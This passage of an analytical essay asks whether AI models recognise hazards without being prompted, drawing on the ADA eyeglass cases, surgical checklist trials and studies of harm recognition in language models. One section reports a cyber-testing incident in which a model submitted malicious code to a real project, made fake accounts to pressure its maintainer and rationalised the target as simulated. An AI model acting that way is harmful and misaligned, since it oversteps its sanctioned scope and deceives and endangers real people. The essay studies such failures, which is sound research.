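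Another difference is that the driver can reach for her own glasses, whereas the hotel or its vendor has to supply the safety prompt. Vetter and Jaster argue that having the right internal mechanism doesn't always amount to having an ability because, in one important sense of the word, the agent must also be able to start the action. They mention a person with a phobia who would touch a spider if she tried, but can't bring herself to try. A model that would check if told to, but never starts a check itself, may lack the ability in this sense.

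### Two pilots who wore glasses

American courts and legislators have had to decide whether to measure people with their glasses on or off. In 1992 Karen Sutton and Kimberly Hinton, twin sisters who were severely short-sighted, applied to United Air Lines to be pilots. Without lenses, each had vision of 20/200 or worse in her right eye and even worse vision in her left. A person with 20/200 vision can make out at 20 feet only what someone with normal sight can make out at 200. With lenses, both sisters had 20/20 vision or better. They met United's requirements for age, education and experience, and had the federal certificates they needed. But United ended their interviews because it required pilots to have at least 20/100 vision without lenses.

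The twins sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which protects people with an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. To qualify, they needed the court to consider their eyesight without lenses. United had rejected them because of their eyesight without lenses, but it argued that the court should consider their eyesight with lenses.

In the US Supreme Court's *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc* (1999), seven of the nine justices agreed with United. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, gave three main reasons:

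- The Act uses the present tense. An impairment has to limit a person now, and it isn't enough that it would limit her if she took off her glasses.
- The Act requires courts to look at each person individually. If they ignored treatment, they would have to guess how a condition affects people in general, and would end up treating every diabetic as disabled, however well insulin worked for that person.
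- Congress had written into the Act that about 43 million Americans had disabilities. More than 100 million needed corrective lenses, so Congress could not have meant to count people without their aids.

The majority added that an aid doesn't automatically end a disability. Someone with an artificial leg may still be substantially limited in walking or running, and the Act would then protect that person.

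Justice Stevens, joined in dissent by Justice Breyer, thought the majority had misunderstood the definition's purpose. Counting as disabled only lets a person ask the employer for a legitimate reason for rejecting them, and United could still have won by showing that pilots needed good eyesight without lenses. Stevens also objected that the majority's reading took protection away from people because they had found ways to overcome their impairments. If an employer refused out of prejudice to hire someone with an artificial leg, that person might have no claim because the leg worked so well.

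Stevens denied that measuring people without their aids requires guesswork, saying it is "just as easy" to test the twins' eyesight with their glasses on as with them off. His argument works well for glasses but less well for insulin, since no doctor would withhold insulin from a diabetic as a test. Language models can be tested both ways, as eyesight can, by running the same model on the same manuals with and without a safety prompt and recording both results, which takes some computing time.

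In the ADA Amendments Act of 2008, Congress kept essentially the same definition of disability but rejected the Court's interpretation of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ADA Amendments Act*. The new rules, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, require courts to ignore the benefits of medication, artificial limbs, hearing aids and many other measures when they decide whether an impairment substantially limits someone. But courts must consider the benefits of "ordinary eyeglasses or contact lenses", meaning lenses intended to correct a person's vision fully. This exception doesn't cover magnifiers or other devices that enhance an image.

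Under the exception, the twins' eyesight would probably still not count as substantially limiting. But in a separate section of the U.S. Code, Congress barred employers from selecting workers by their uncorrected eyesight unless they show that the requirement is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An airline with United's rule would now have to justify it, which is roughly what Stevens had wanted.

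### Measuring for a purpose

The main rule of 2008 makes sense as a protection against prejudice. According to a Senate report that Stevens quoted, employers often refused jobs to qualified people whose diabetes or epilepsy was under control. Medicine can stop a person's seizures without changing an employer's attitude to epilepsy. If courts considered only how well people functioned with their medicine, they would exclude many of those Congress wanted to protect.

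Aids may be relevant, however, to deciding whether someone can do a job safely, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act in the workplace, explains in its *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*. A court can thus consider a worker without her hearing aid when it decides whether the Act protects her, and with it when it decides whether she is qualified. The two decisions are consistent because the first concerns who is exposed to a kind of unfair treatment, and the second concerns how she will perform at work.

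A hearing aid and a pair of glasses do much the same job for different senses, yet the Act treats them differently. The most likely reason has less to do with how the aids work than with who uses them. When Justice Ginsburg agreed with the majority in 1999, she noted that people with poor eyesight belong to every social class and are not a group with a history of exclusion. Breyer also suggested in his dissent that regulators could exclude some people who wear glasses if the law proved too broad.

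Glasses are an example to use carefully, because they are so common that we hardly notice them, and this may be part of why the driver's ability seems so obviously her own. The Act's list of aids also includes "qualified readers", people who read aloud to someone who can't see the page. If a passenger read every sign aloud to the driver, we would be much less inclined to say that she could read them. A checking scaffold in which a second model reviews each translation is more like the passenger than the glasses.

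The Act's idea of an aid does not match the boundary between narrow and wide ability either. Courts must also ignore the benefits of "learned behavioral or adaptive neurological modifications". For example, a person who is blind in one eye may have learned to turn her head further to see what is beside her. This habit is part of what she is like, so on Vihvelin's account it contributes to her narrow abilities, but a court must disregard it as it would a hearing aid. Similarly, if a developer trained a model to check for dangers without being asked, the model would gain a narrow ability, but someone studying the effect of that training would want to measure the model without the training.

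The right way to measure a model therefore depends on the purpose. A hotel choosing a translating agent should test it as its staff will use it, with a safety prompt only if they or the vendor will supply one. An engineer deciding whether to add the prompt needs results with and without it, because the difference is what the prompt would contribute. A regulator deciding which products need a checking scaffold should look at how they perform without one, because a product that is safe only with its scaffold still needs it. Congress disregarded the effects of medicine for much the same reason.

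Someone investigating the missed bleach also needs both results, but for different reasons. The first run had no safety prompt, so how often the model flags dangers without one is the most direct evidence of what could be expected of it in that run. The rate with a prompt shows how easily the vendor could have prevented the failure. If one added sentence would have caught nearly every danger, and the vendor knew this, then the model's excellent results with the prompt strengthen the case against the vendor, but not by themselves the case against the model.

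## Aids that direct attention: the checklist comparison

Hospital checklists direct attention much as a safety prompt does. Researchers have studied how hospital staff work with and without them, using data from hundreds of thousands of patients.

### What a checklist supplies

The best-known example is the World Health Organization (WHO)'s 2008 Surgical Safety Checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, whether the patient has a known allergy, whether someone has given antibiotics within the past hour, and whether the count of needles and sponges is complete.

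Each question on the checklist comes up while the team can still act on the answer. Because the order is fixed, nobody has to decide what to check next or remember what they have already checked. Someone has to answer aloud, so the others can hear if a step is missing. The list also makes it easier for junior staff to speak up, since a nurse who reads out the next item is following a routine rather than challenging the surgeon.

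Glasses do none of this, and they work all the time without the driver having to answer anything. A checklist contains no information about the patient, so a surgeon without one can still ask for antibiotics, whereas a driver without her glasses can't read a distant sign. The checklist therefore seems a better comparison if you think the hotel's bare model could have noticed the bleach.

### What happened in hospitals

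Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, followed 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan, in a programme to prevent infections from central venous catheters, tubes that end in a large vein near the heart. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, using full protective barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible and removing catheters the patient no longer needed. Within three months, the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by the end of the 18-month follow-up.

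The checklist was one part of this programme. The units also trained their staff, put the supplies in a special cart, told teams their infection rates and, except in emergencies, stopped clinicians who skipped a step. Pronovost and colleagues did not measure the effect of each part. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. At the other hospitals, a doctor who didn't use it may have had none to hand, in which case a reminder wouldn't have helped. The study had no control group, but *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study of a patient safety programme, reports that later controlled research suggests the effects were probably real.

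The WHO checklist had its first large test in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients for whom teams carried out all six of the safety steps being tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Haynes and colleagues called the mechanism "less clear", and noted that people may have worked more carefully because they knew someone was observing them.

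Results were much weaker when a whole health system adopted checklists. In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. With so many patients, the study would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths.

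Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 92% of operations at first and 98% or more later. But the province did not require team training. Urbach and colleagues suggest that teams may not have followed the checklist properly and that the earlier studies may have exaggerated its benefits.

A randomised trial in Norway had more favourable results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of procedures. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. The 11.5% and 1.0% figures exclude the roughly one quarter of operations in which teams skipped some or all of the checklist. When Haugen and colleagues included those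 operations, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points.

Reviews of the whole literature reach cautious conclusions. González Mariño's *Safety of surgery* (2024) assessed three meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. All three linked the WHO checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in them "critically low". *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies and found clearer benefits for communication and safety culture than for patients' health. Only 38% of those studies described how teams had completed the checklist. The checklist probably prevents some harm when teams use it seriously, but nobody knows how much.

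### The argument that the skill was already there

If the checklist does help, one can argue that the earlier omissions were lapses, meaning failures to use a capacity the staff had. All eight hospitals in the 2009 study already had antibiotics and pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, but their staff used them inconsistently. With the checklist, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%. The list doesn't teach anyone how to give an antibiotic, so the staff must have already known how. On this view, the hotel's model had a similar lapse when it missed the bleach.

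A trial in India supports the premise that a checklist doesn't supply skill. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports on 60 pairs of health facilities. One facility in each pair, chosen at random, received a childbirth checklist and coaching in its use. The programme provided no clinical training and no supplies apart from copies of the list. After two months, birth attendants with the checklist carried out 73% of the practices that observers measured, compared with 42% in the other facilities. Yet the rate of death or serious harm to mothers and babies was almost the same, at 15.1% in the facilities with the checklist and 15.3% in the others.

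Semrau and colleagues list gaps in technical skill and in supplies of medicine among the possible reasons for the result. Consistent with this, attendants with the checklist measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. A safety prompt likewise can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

The argument is weaker when it moves from skill to lapses. Being able to give an antibiotic is different from being able to remember it consistently at the right time. Teams that got it right for 56% of patients clearly had the first ability, but they were not reliable enough to have the second. At one of the eight hospitals, teams made and recorded an objective assessment of the patient's airway in 0.5% of cases before the checklist and 94% after. Lapses can't explain the earlier rate, because a lapse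 is an exception to a record of success. Either the assessment wasn't part of how the teams worked, or they made it without writing it down.

Even experts with a checklist can fail to raise a question they could easily answer. In *Prompting Physicians to Address a Daily Checklist and Process of Care*, Weiss, Moazed and colleagues (2011) studied two teams in one Chicago intensive care unit that used the same daily checklist. In one team, a doctor with no patients of their own attended most rounds and asked about any of six topics that the others had overlooked. If the team hadn't discussed a catheter, for example, the doctor would say how many days it had been in place and ask, "Do you want to continue it?" The doctor had to raise at least one overlooked topic on 65% of the patient-days observed.

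In that team, 10.0% of patients died in hospital, compared with 20.8% in the team that had only the checklist. The checklist-only team did no better than the unit had done before the checklist existed. The study was small and not randomised, and its apparent effect on deaths may not be real. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes a randomised trial in 118 Brazilian intensive care units that combined checklists, daily goals and prompting, and found no significant difference in hospital deaths. But the Chicago figure for overlooked topics doesn't depend on the deaths, and it shows that specialists who knew how to manage a catheter often didn't think to discuss it.

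The hotel's model may be similar. If it usually flags dangers without being asked, its failure to mention the bleach was a lapse. But if it does so in one manual out of 200, its success with a safety prompt shows only that it has the relevant chemical knowledge.

### A capacity that belongs to the team

Some items on the WHO checklist prompt team members to share information, as well as reminding individuals of tasks. Before the first cut, the surgeon tells the others how much blood the patient may lose and which steps are unusual, the anaesthetist raises concerns about the patient, and the nurses confirm that the equipment is sterile and available. None of the eight hospitals held formal team briefings before the study. Without a briefing, a surgeon might expect heavy bleeding and an anaesthetist might know that the patient would tolerate it badly, but neither would know both facts. Sharing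 them would let the team foresee a danger that no member could have foreseen alone.

One hospital's results fit this explanation. Its teams carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% with it, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better performance of those steps can't explain the drop. The new briefings might, but so might the effect of being observed or some other change the study didn't measure. Haynes and colleagues also could not measure how consistently teams held the briefings.

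Both explanations can be right, because they fit different checklist items. The team explanation adds little when a doctor forgets to wash her hands, since she doesn't need anyone else's knowledge to do better. But a danger that two people can see only by combining what they know is a poor example of an individual lapse.

A nurse who sees a doctor skip a step has already noticed the problem and may only lack the authority to intervene. According to Weiss and colleagues, the Michigan programme gave bedside nurses that authority, with open support from hospital administrators. For a model that recognises a danger but can return only a Portuguese text, the equivalent would be a space for comments to the client. If the model then starts giving warnings, this space may have let it report what it had already recognised.

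The team explanation doesn't apply to the hotel's safety prompt, which adds a sentence but no second checker. It can apply to a checking scaffold with a second model. If the second model is given page 40, which identifies product B as an acid, and the first is given only page 12, the pair can find a danger that neither could find alone. But if the second model is a copy of the first and is given the same text, it adds no new knowledge, so its success is evidence of what those weights can do when checking is their only task.

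### Grades of help

The table puts five kinds of aid in rough order, from the least help with noticing to the most.

| Aid | What it contributes | In a hospital | For the hotel's translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pause | A chance to look again | The team stops before the first cut | The scaffold sends the draft back and asks for a final version |
| General reminder | The idea of looking for harm | "Does anyone have a concern?" | "Check for anything that could injure a reader" |
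| Named category of harm | The kind of harm to look for | "Does the patient have a known allergy?" | "Check for dangerous mixtures of chemicals" |
| Step-by-step procedure | A method for finding it | A protocol for checking each drug against the others | "List every product, say what it contains, and say what happens if a cleaner combines it with the others" |
| The answer itself | The finding | A nurse says that the patient is allergic to the drug | A second model reports that page 12 produces chlorine gas |

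The Chicago doctor's question about the catheter is just below the last row, because it gave the team the relevant fact and left them only the decision. OpenAI's automated review goes beyond the last row, because it can replace an unsafe answer with a notice without the first model having to confirm the finding.

The order is not strict. A procedure such as "for each instruction, say who will follow it and what could happen to them" breaks the search into small steps but mentions no chemicals, so it may reveal less about the bleach than the words "dangerous mixtures" do.

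How much an aid reveals is also separate from how hard it is to ignore. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a recent audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. A model can likewise pass over a sentence in its prompt, whereas a scaffold can hold back the translation until the model has answered a question about safety. Forcing an answer doesn't show the model where the danger is, so the aid stays in the same row of the table. It also doesn't guarantee a real check, because a model could write "no hazards found" every time, much as some of Ontario's teams may have ticked boxes without checking.

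The same question can also reveal more or less about the answer depending on why someone asks it. Surgical teams ask every patient about allergies, so the question doesn't suggest that this patient has one. A vendor could have its model check every document against a standing list of 20 hazards, including chemical mixtures. But if an investigator who already knows about the bleach writes a prompt about mixtures alone, the prompt reveals much of what the model should find. A model that passes this test might have missed the bleach under any prompt that someone would have written before knowing about it.

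### Where a lapse stops being plausible

The best evidence that a model lapsed is that it finds the bleach after a bare pause. It had to think of looking for danger, choose where to look and recognise what it found. The scaffold gave it only a second chance, as when a careless translator rereads a page and sees the problem at once.

The claim is still plausible after a general reminder, but it needs more support. The model has shown that it can search a long manual and pick out the danger, but not that it can start the search on its own, which is what the hotel wanted. Calling the first failure a lapse would also require evidence that the model fairly often looks for dangers unasked.

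When the prompt names the category of harm, success with that prompt is no longer enough to make a lapse plausible. Following a housekeeping manual can also lead to injuries from ladders, wiring, hot water or heavy lifting, so thinking of chemical mixtures is a large part of noticing this danger. Other evidence could still show a lapse. We would say that a trained chemist had lapsed if he found the gas only when asked about mixtures, because we expect chemists to catch such things unasked. For a model, the corresponding evidence would be its record on similar manuals without a safety prompt.

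A model that succeeds by following a step-by-step procedure can carry out a search that someone else designed. This is an assisted ability, like that of a trainee who can find a drug interaction by following a protocol but wouldn't know how to look for one without it. If the aid supplies the answer, the model only has to repeat it, so its success is no evidence that it could have noticed anything.

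## Harm recognised only when asked: the evidence

Whether the hotel's model lapsed depends largely on how it handles similar texts when nobody tells it to look for danger. Several research groups have compared models' behaviour during a task with their answers to questions about harm. Their material included hateful text, film recommendations for teenagers and an attack on a software project, but no cleaning manuals.

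When a model goes ahead with something harmful, it may be unable to recognise the harm even when asked, it may recognise the harm only when asked, or it may recognise the harm without being asked and go ahead anyway. All three failures can produce the same fluent translation, so an experiment can't tell them apart just by counting bad outputs.

### Harmful passages in harmless tasks

Chu and colleagues, whose translation results came up earlier, built their test from 1,357 harmful passages, each a few hundred words or less. They had a model without safety restrictions answer harmful questions in ten categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, and kept the answers that OpenAI's automated content classifier marked as harmful. Two people then read a sample of 400 and, after discussing their disagreements, labelled every one harmful.

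The researchers gave each passage to nine models, once with each of nine ordinary tasks. Translating, polishing and summarising mostly rework the user's text. Other tasks, such as writing a story based on the passage, combine that text with the model's own knowledge, and the rest mainly require new writing. They ran the same classifier on the 12,213 responses from each model.

In translation, the models produced harmful output for 51.2% of the passages on average, and Qwen3 did so for 95.6%. The average was 40.0% for summaries and only 7.1% for new posts on the passage's topic. Across all nine tasks, Llama 3 had the lowest rate, at 4.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest, at 44.8%. Newer models did not always have lower rates than older ones. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 35.5%, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

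The differences between tasks result partly from the tasks themselves. A faithful translation of a hateful passage is itself hateful, so the translation figure is close to the share of passages that the models translated. A new post on the same topic can be harmless even if the model did not detect the hate in the passage. The classifier agreed with human judges on only about 80% of a sample of responses.

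In a smaller experiment, six models did the same task, writing posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied passage alone or the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful output was 31.9 percentage points higher with the passage alone, and three other models also did worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that models scrutinise text from a user less than text they produce from their own training. If so, the hotel's manual would have received less scrutiny because the danger came from the client.

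Training may partly explain this. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from a large public dataset of human preferences, of the kind developers use to make models helpful and harmless, and found none that resembled a translation task. A model trained on such data would get plenty of practice at refusing harmful requests but little at noticing harmful material inside a harmless request.

### The effect of an instruction to check

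Chu and colleagues tested the effect of a safety prompt by asking six models from before 2025 to translate 94 hateful passages. One prompt gave only the task, and another also told the model not to perform a safety check. The third told it to check first whether the passage "is violated or not", presumably meaning whether it breaks a content policy, and then to translate. This time people judged the output.

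When the models were instructed to check, harmful output fell below 5% in Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and from 100% to 27.7% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chu and colleagues conclude from these results that the ability "is not always activated", and describe the unprompted models as possible "unwitting accomplices".

The instruction not to check made little difference to most models, which suggests that they weren't checking much anyway. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, whose harmful output rose by 23.4 points. It may have been checking some passages unasked and stopped when instructed to, or it may have interpreted the instruction as permission to translate anything.

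Chu and colleagues did not run the check on any harmless passages. They report no over-rejection, meaning refusal of acceptable material, which they attribute to every passage being a severe violation. They accept that it could occur with milder material, such as a text that explains what a slur means. A model that called every passage harmful and refused it after being told to check would have had a perfect score, and its verdicts would always have matched its actions. The results therefore show that the instruction made models refuse hateful passages, but even the match rate of over 93.5% doesn't show that it made them distinguish hateful passages from harmless ones.

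The instruction to check also included the words "think and answer step by step", which the plain request did not, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. Harding and Sharadin argue that step-by-step reasoning can make an attempt more likely to succeed, whereas a safety prompt mainly changes what the model attempts. A prompt that requested step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a check would have separated the two effects.

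Hateful text was also the category that models already handled best. In the main experiment, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced almost no harmful output from it in any of the nine tasks, according to the classifier. These three had little room to improve, so most of the evidence for a large effect comes from the other three models, especially GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Even a large effect might reflect the change in instructions rather than a change in what the model recognises. A model could recognise a passage as hateful in both conditions but translate it by default. An instruction to check for violations suggests that the user wants the model to act on them, so it might then refuse.

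### Verdicts with and without the question

A better test of recognition includes harmless texts and penalises false alarms. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, ran such a test on eight openly available models, using five public datasets for detecting harmful content. They asked each model directly whether each input was harmful and scored the answers with the F1 measure, which combines the share of harmful inputs that were flagged with the share of flagged inputs that were harmful. The models scored between 82.9 and 86.7 out of 100. On a dataset that was half harmful, a model that flagged everything would score about 67, so these models were doing more than reacting to the word "harmful" in the question.

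Yang and colleagues then looked for signs of recognition without asking. After a model has read a prompt, one can calculate how likely it is to begin its reply with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" or an agreement such as "Of course". For a prompt *x*, their score is

*s*(*x*) = ℓ_ref(*x*) − ℓ_agr(*x*)

where ℓ_ref is the average log-probability per token of a set of refusing openings, and ℓ_agr is the same average for a set of agreeing ones. A high score means that the model leans towards refusing. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the method counts the prompt as harmful.

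This method scored between 78.6 and 86.1, and did slightly better than the direct question for three of the eight models. The direct question had its largest lead on Qwen3-32B, which scored 85.9 when asked and 78.6 when not. Much of what these models can report about harm therefore affects how they are inclined to reply before anyone raises the subject.

That inclination may not be enough to change the reply, because a prompt can make refusal ten times more likely than usual and still leave agreement the most likely answer. The researchers also chose the openings by searching for those that best separated harmful from benign prompts in a labelled sample, so some of the skill in sorting prompts came from the search. We also can't infer from a model's inclination to refuse a harmful request that it would react to one dangerous paragraph in a long manual it is translating.

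Other researchers look for a pattern that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones in a model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. If the pattern for harmful prompts appears and the model still complies, it seems to have recognised the harm.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives reasons for caution about apparent cases of a model recognising harm without acting on it. An internal detector, Latent Guard, flagged harmful prompts that three models had apparently answered (45, 218 and 143 prompts respectively). A search had found no stock refusal phrases in the replies, and the models had shown no strong tendency to open with a refusal. But when the researchers read the beginnings of twelve replies, they found that two were refusals in unusual words. About half contained hedges or disclaimers,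 or answered a cleaned-up version of the request, and only three or four complied outright. In most of the twelve, therefore, the model had acted on the harm to some extent.

The paper's main result is that detectors faithful to the model do no better than the model's own behaviour when both raise the same number of false alarms. Some less faithful detectors don't use the model's internal activity. A program that processes only the words in a prompt can often detect that the prompt is harmful, but this is no evidence that the model has recognised the harm. Even a detector that reads internal activity may pick up information that the model has but doesn't use in its reply.

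### One word in a request

A cue can also come from the request itself. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, told six models that the user was a teenager, then sent them 43 requests that touched on a familiar danger, such as vaping or sexual content, and 75 ordinary requests for films or television series. A language model judged whether each response was suitable for a teenager.

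Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable responses to none of the first group but to 80% of the ordinary requests, often recommending films and series with adult ratings. The gap was 54.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 48.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smallest gap, 14.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash, could be due to chance.

The researchers then changed one phrase in each ordinary request, for example from "a good movie" to "an explicit movie". When the request included "explicit" or "naughty", unsuitable responses fell by 14.7 to 57.3 points in five of the models, although the change in Claude Haiku 4.5 was not statistically significant. Unsuitable responses rose by 57.3 to 60.0 points in Gemini 3 Flash.

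Misra and colleagues point out that the new word changes the request. Someone who asks for an explicit film is asking for something a teenager shouldn't be given, and the improvement came largely from more frequent refusals. So although all the models had the user's age in both versions, the improvement doesn't establish that the word activated something they already knew about teenagers. Nor does refusing to recommend an explicit film show that a model can choose a suitable one.

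Misra and colleagues also traced the word's effect inside two models with a technique called activation patching. They ran both versions of a request and copied the internal activity for the changed word from one run into the other. Copying it changed the responses in both directions, but only in the models' early layers, which other research associates with the meanings of words and short phrases. This suggests that the models were reacting more to the word itself than to the thought of a teenager watching the film. If so, a safety prompt that mentions harm might also work partly by making refusal more likely, whatever the text says.

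### Replays of a real attack

The clearest conflict between a model's answers and its actions comes from a July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring the model's hacking skills by having it break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access during the test, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

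*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a scaffold periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the live public internet, that the attack would affect real people, and that it wouldn't lead to the flag. They then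 either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or stopped there and asked it about the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Only adding a section that told it not to attack made a large difference, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

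The clarifications gave the model far more information than a safety prompt would, since they stated the harm outright, but they improved its answers without changing its actions. In apparent conflict with this, Chu and colleagues found that verdicts and actions nearly always matched. But their models gave a verdict and then acted on it in the same response, so the verdict was part of the text the model was continuing. In the replays, the model gave its answer in a separate continuation of the same summary, and that answer was never in the run that carried out the attack. A checking scaffold that put the question to the model during its work and kept the answer in its context might therefore do better than these results suggest.

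Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The question about harm to real people itself mentions the harm, so it leaves less for the model to notice on its own.

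A model can also recognise a harm when asked early in a task and deny it when asked later. As an attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although most of the evidence it was receiving suggested the maintainer was real. Some of its reasons were poor. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the errors always favoured carrying on with the task.

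When nobody asked about harm, the models' written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model attacked without writing anything about harm, so it seems to recognise harm only when asked. When it did mention harm, it often added that the target was probably simulated. A model that believes the target is simulated has considered the harm and dismissed it, which is different from recognising the harm and not caring.

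A wider test of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios raises the same difficulty. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. GPT-6 Astra wrote about real-world harm in 99% of its attacking runs, but in 89% of all its runs it also stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have concluded that nobody could get hurt, rather than recognising the harm and going ahead anyway. Written reasoning is also uncertain evidence, since a model may not write down everything that affects what it does.

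### Sorting the failures

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, and scores recognition and refusal separately. One judge decides whether a response shows awareness of the specific hazard, even if the model goes on to help. Another decides whether the response withholds the help the user asked for. A refusal that doesn't show why the request is unsafe counts as a failure to recognise the hazard. By this standard, some of the refusals Chu and colleagues obtained might not count as recognition.

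The two judgements can't distinguish a model that would not recognise the hazard even if asked from one that would, because neither model's response shows any sign of recognising it. Telling them apart also requires asking the model directly about the hazard. The table sorts the findings using all three measurements.

| Failure | Closest evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognising the harm, even when asked | GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful translations after an instruction to check; wrong answers to the direct question in *Prefix Probing* | A clearer question might have produced a better answer |
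| Recognising it only when asked | The fall in harmful translations after an instruction to check; attacks in the replays with no mention of harm | The first had no harmless passages; in the second, the model may have left its recognition unwritten |
| Recognising it without acting on it | Attacks in the replays that mention harm; the few outright compliant replies that Latent Guard flagged | The model may have believed that the target was simulated; a detector's signal may play no part in the reply |

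GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs in two rows because it recognised most of the hateful passages only when told to check, and missed others even then. When told to check, it still produced harmful translations of about 26 of the 94 passages. Its verdicts and actions matched in more than 93.5% of cases, so at most about six of those translations can have followed a verdict that the passage was harmful. In the rest, the model seems to have checked and found nothing wrong.

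The film recommendations don't clearly fit any row. Placing them would require asking each model whether the films it had just recommended were suitable for a teenager. An answer of "no" would show that the model could recognise the problem when asked. If it answered "yes", a reminder to check would probably not have helped.

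## From prompted success to a capacity of the bare model

When a model recognises harm only after a prompt tells it to check, there is a short argument that the ability was in the model from the start. For the hotel's translator, it goes like this:

1. With the safety prompt, the model recognises the danger in the manual.
2. The safety prompt carries no information about this manual.
3. So the weights did the recognising.
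4. So the bare model had the capacity to recognise the danger all along.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend prompting as a way to find out what models can do. They point out that researchers discovered many abilities of language models by trying new prompts, without looking inside the network. For example, models did better on mathematics problems when the prompt included "let's think step by step". Those words contain no mathematics, so it is natural to credit the model with any mathematics in the answer. The safety prompt likewise contains no chemistry, so the knowledge about chlorine seems to be the model's own.

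### What the prompt gives away

One correct warning isn't enough to establish the first premise, because a model told to check might flag every manual. A success is also evidence only about the kind of task tested. Holtzman and Tan mention a model that could decode a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text in the same cipher. Similarly, a model that can warn about bleach may miss a badly wired lamp.

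The premise that the prompt carries no information about the manual is nearly right. "Check for anything that could injure a reader" doesn't mention bleach, but a client's request for a check is some reason to think there is something to find. Models can respond strongly to such hints. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them what share came from an AI. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, five of the six models trained as assistants shifted towards answering "AI" by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as an ideal observer would.

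A hint of this kind makes a model more likely to flag any manual, but it doesn't help the model tell one manual from another, because the same hint accompanies them all. If the model flags the manual with the acidic descaler and passes one that uses water instead, the hint alone can't explain the difference. The premise therefore needs only a small correction, to say that the prompt carries no information about which manuals are dangerous.

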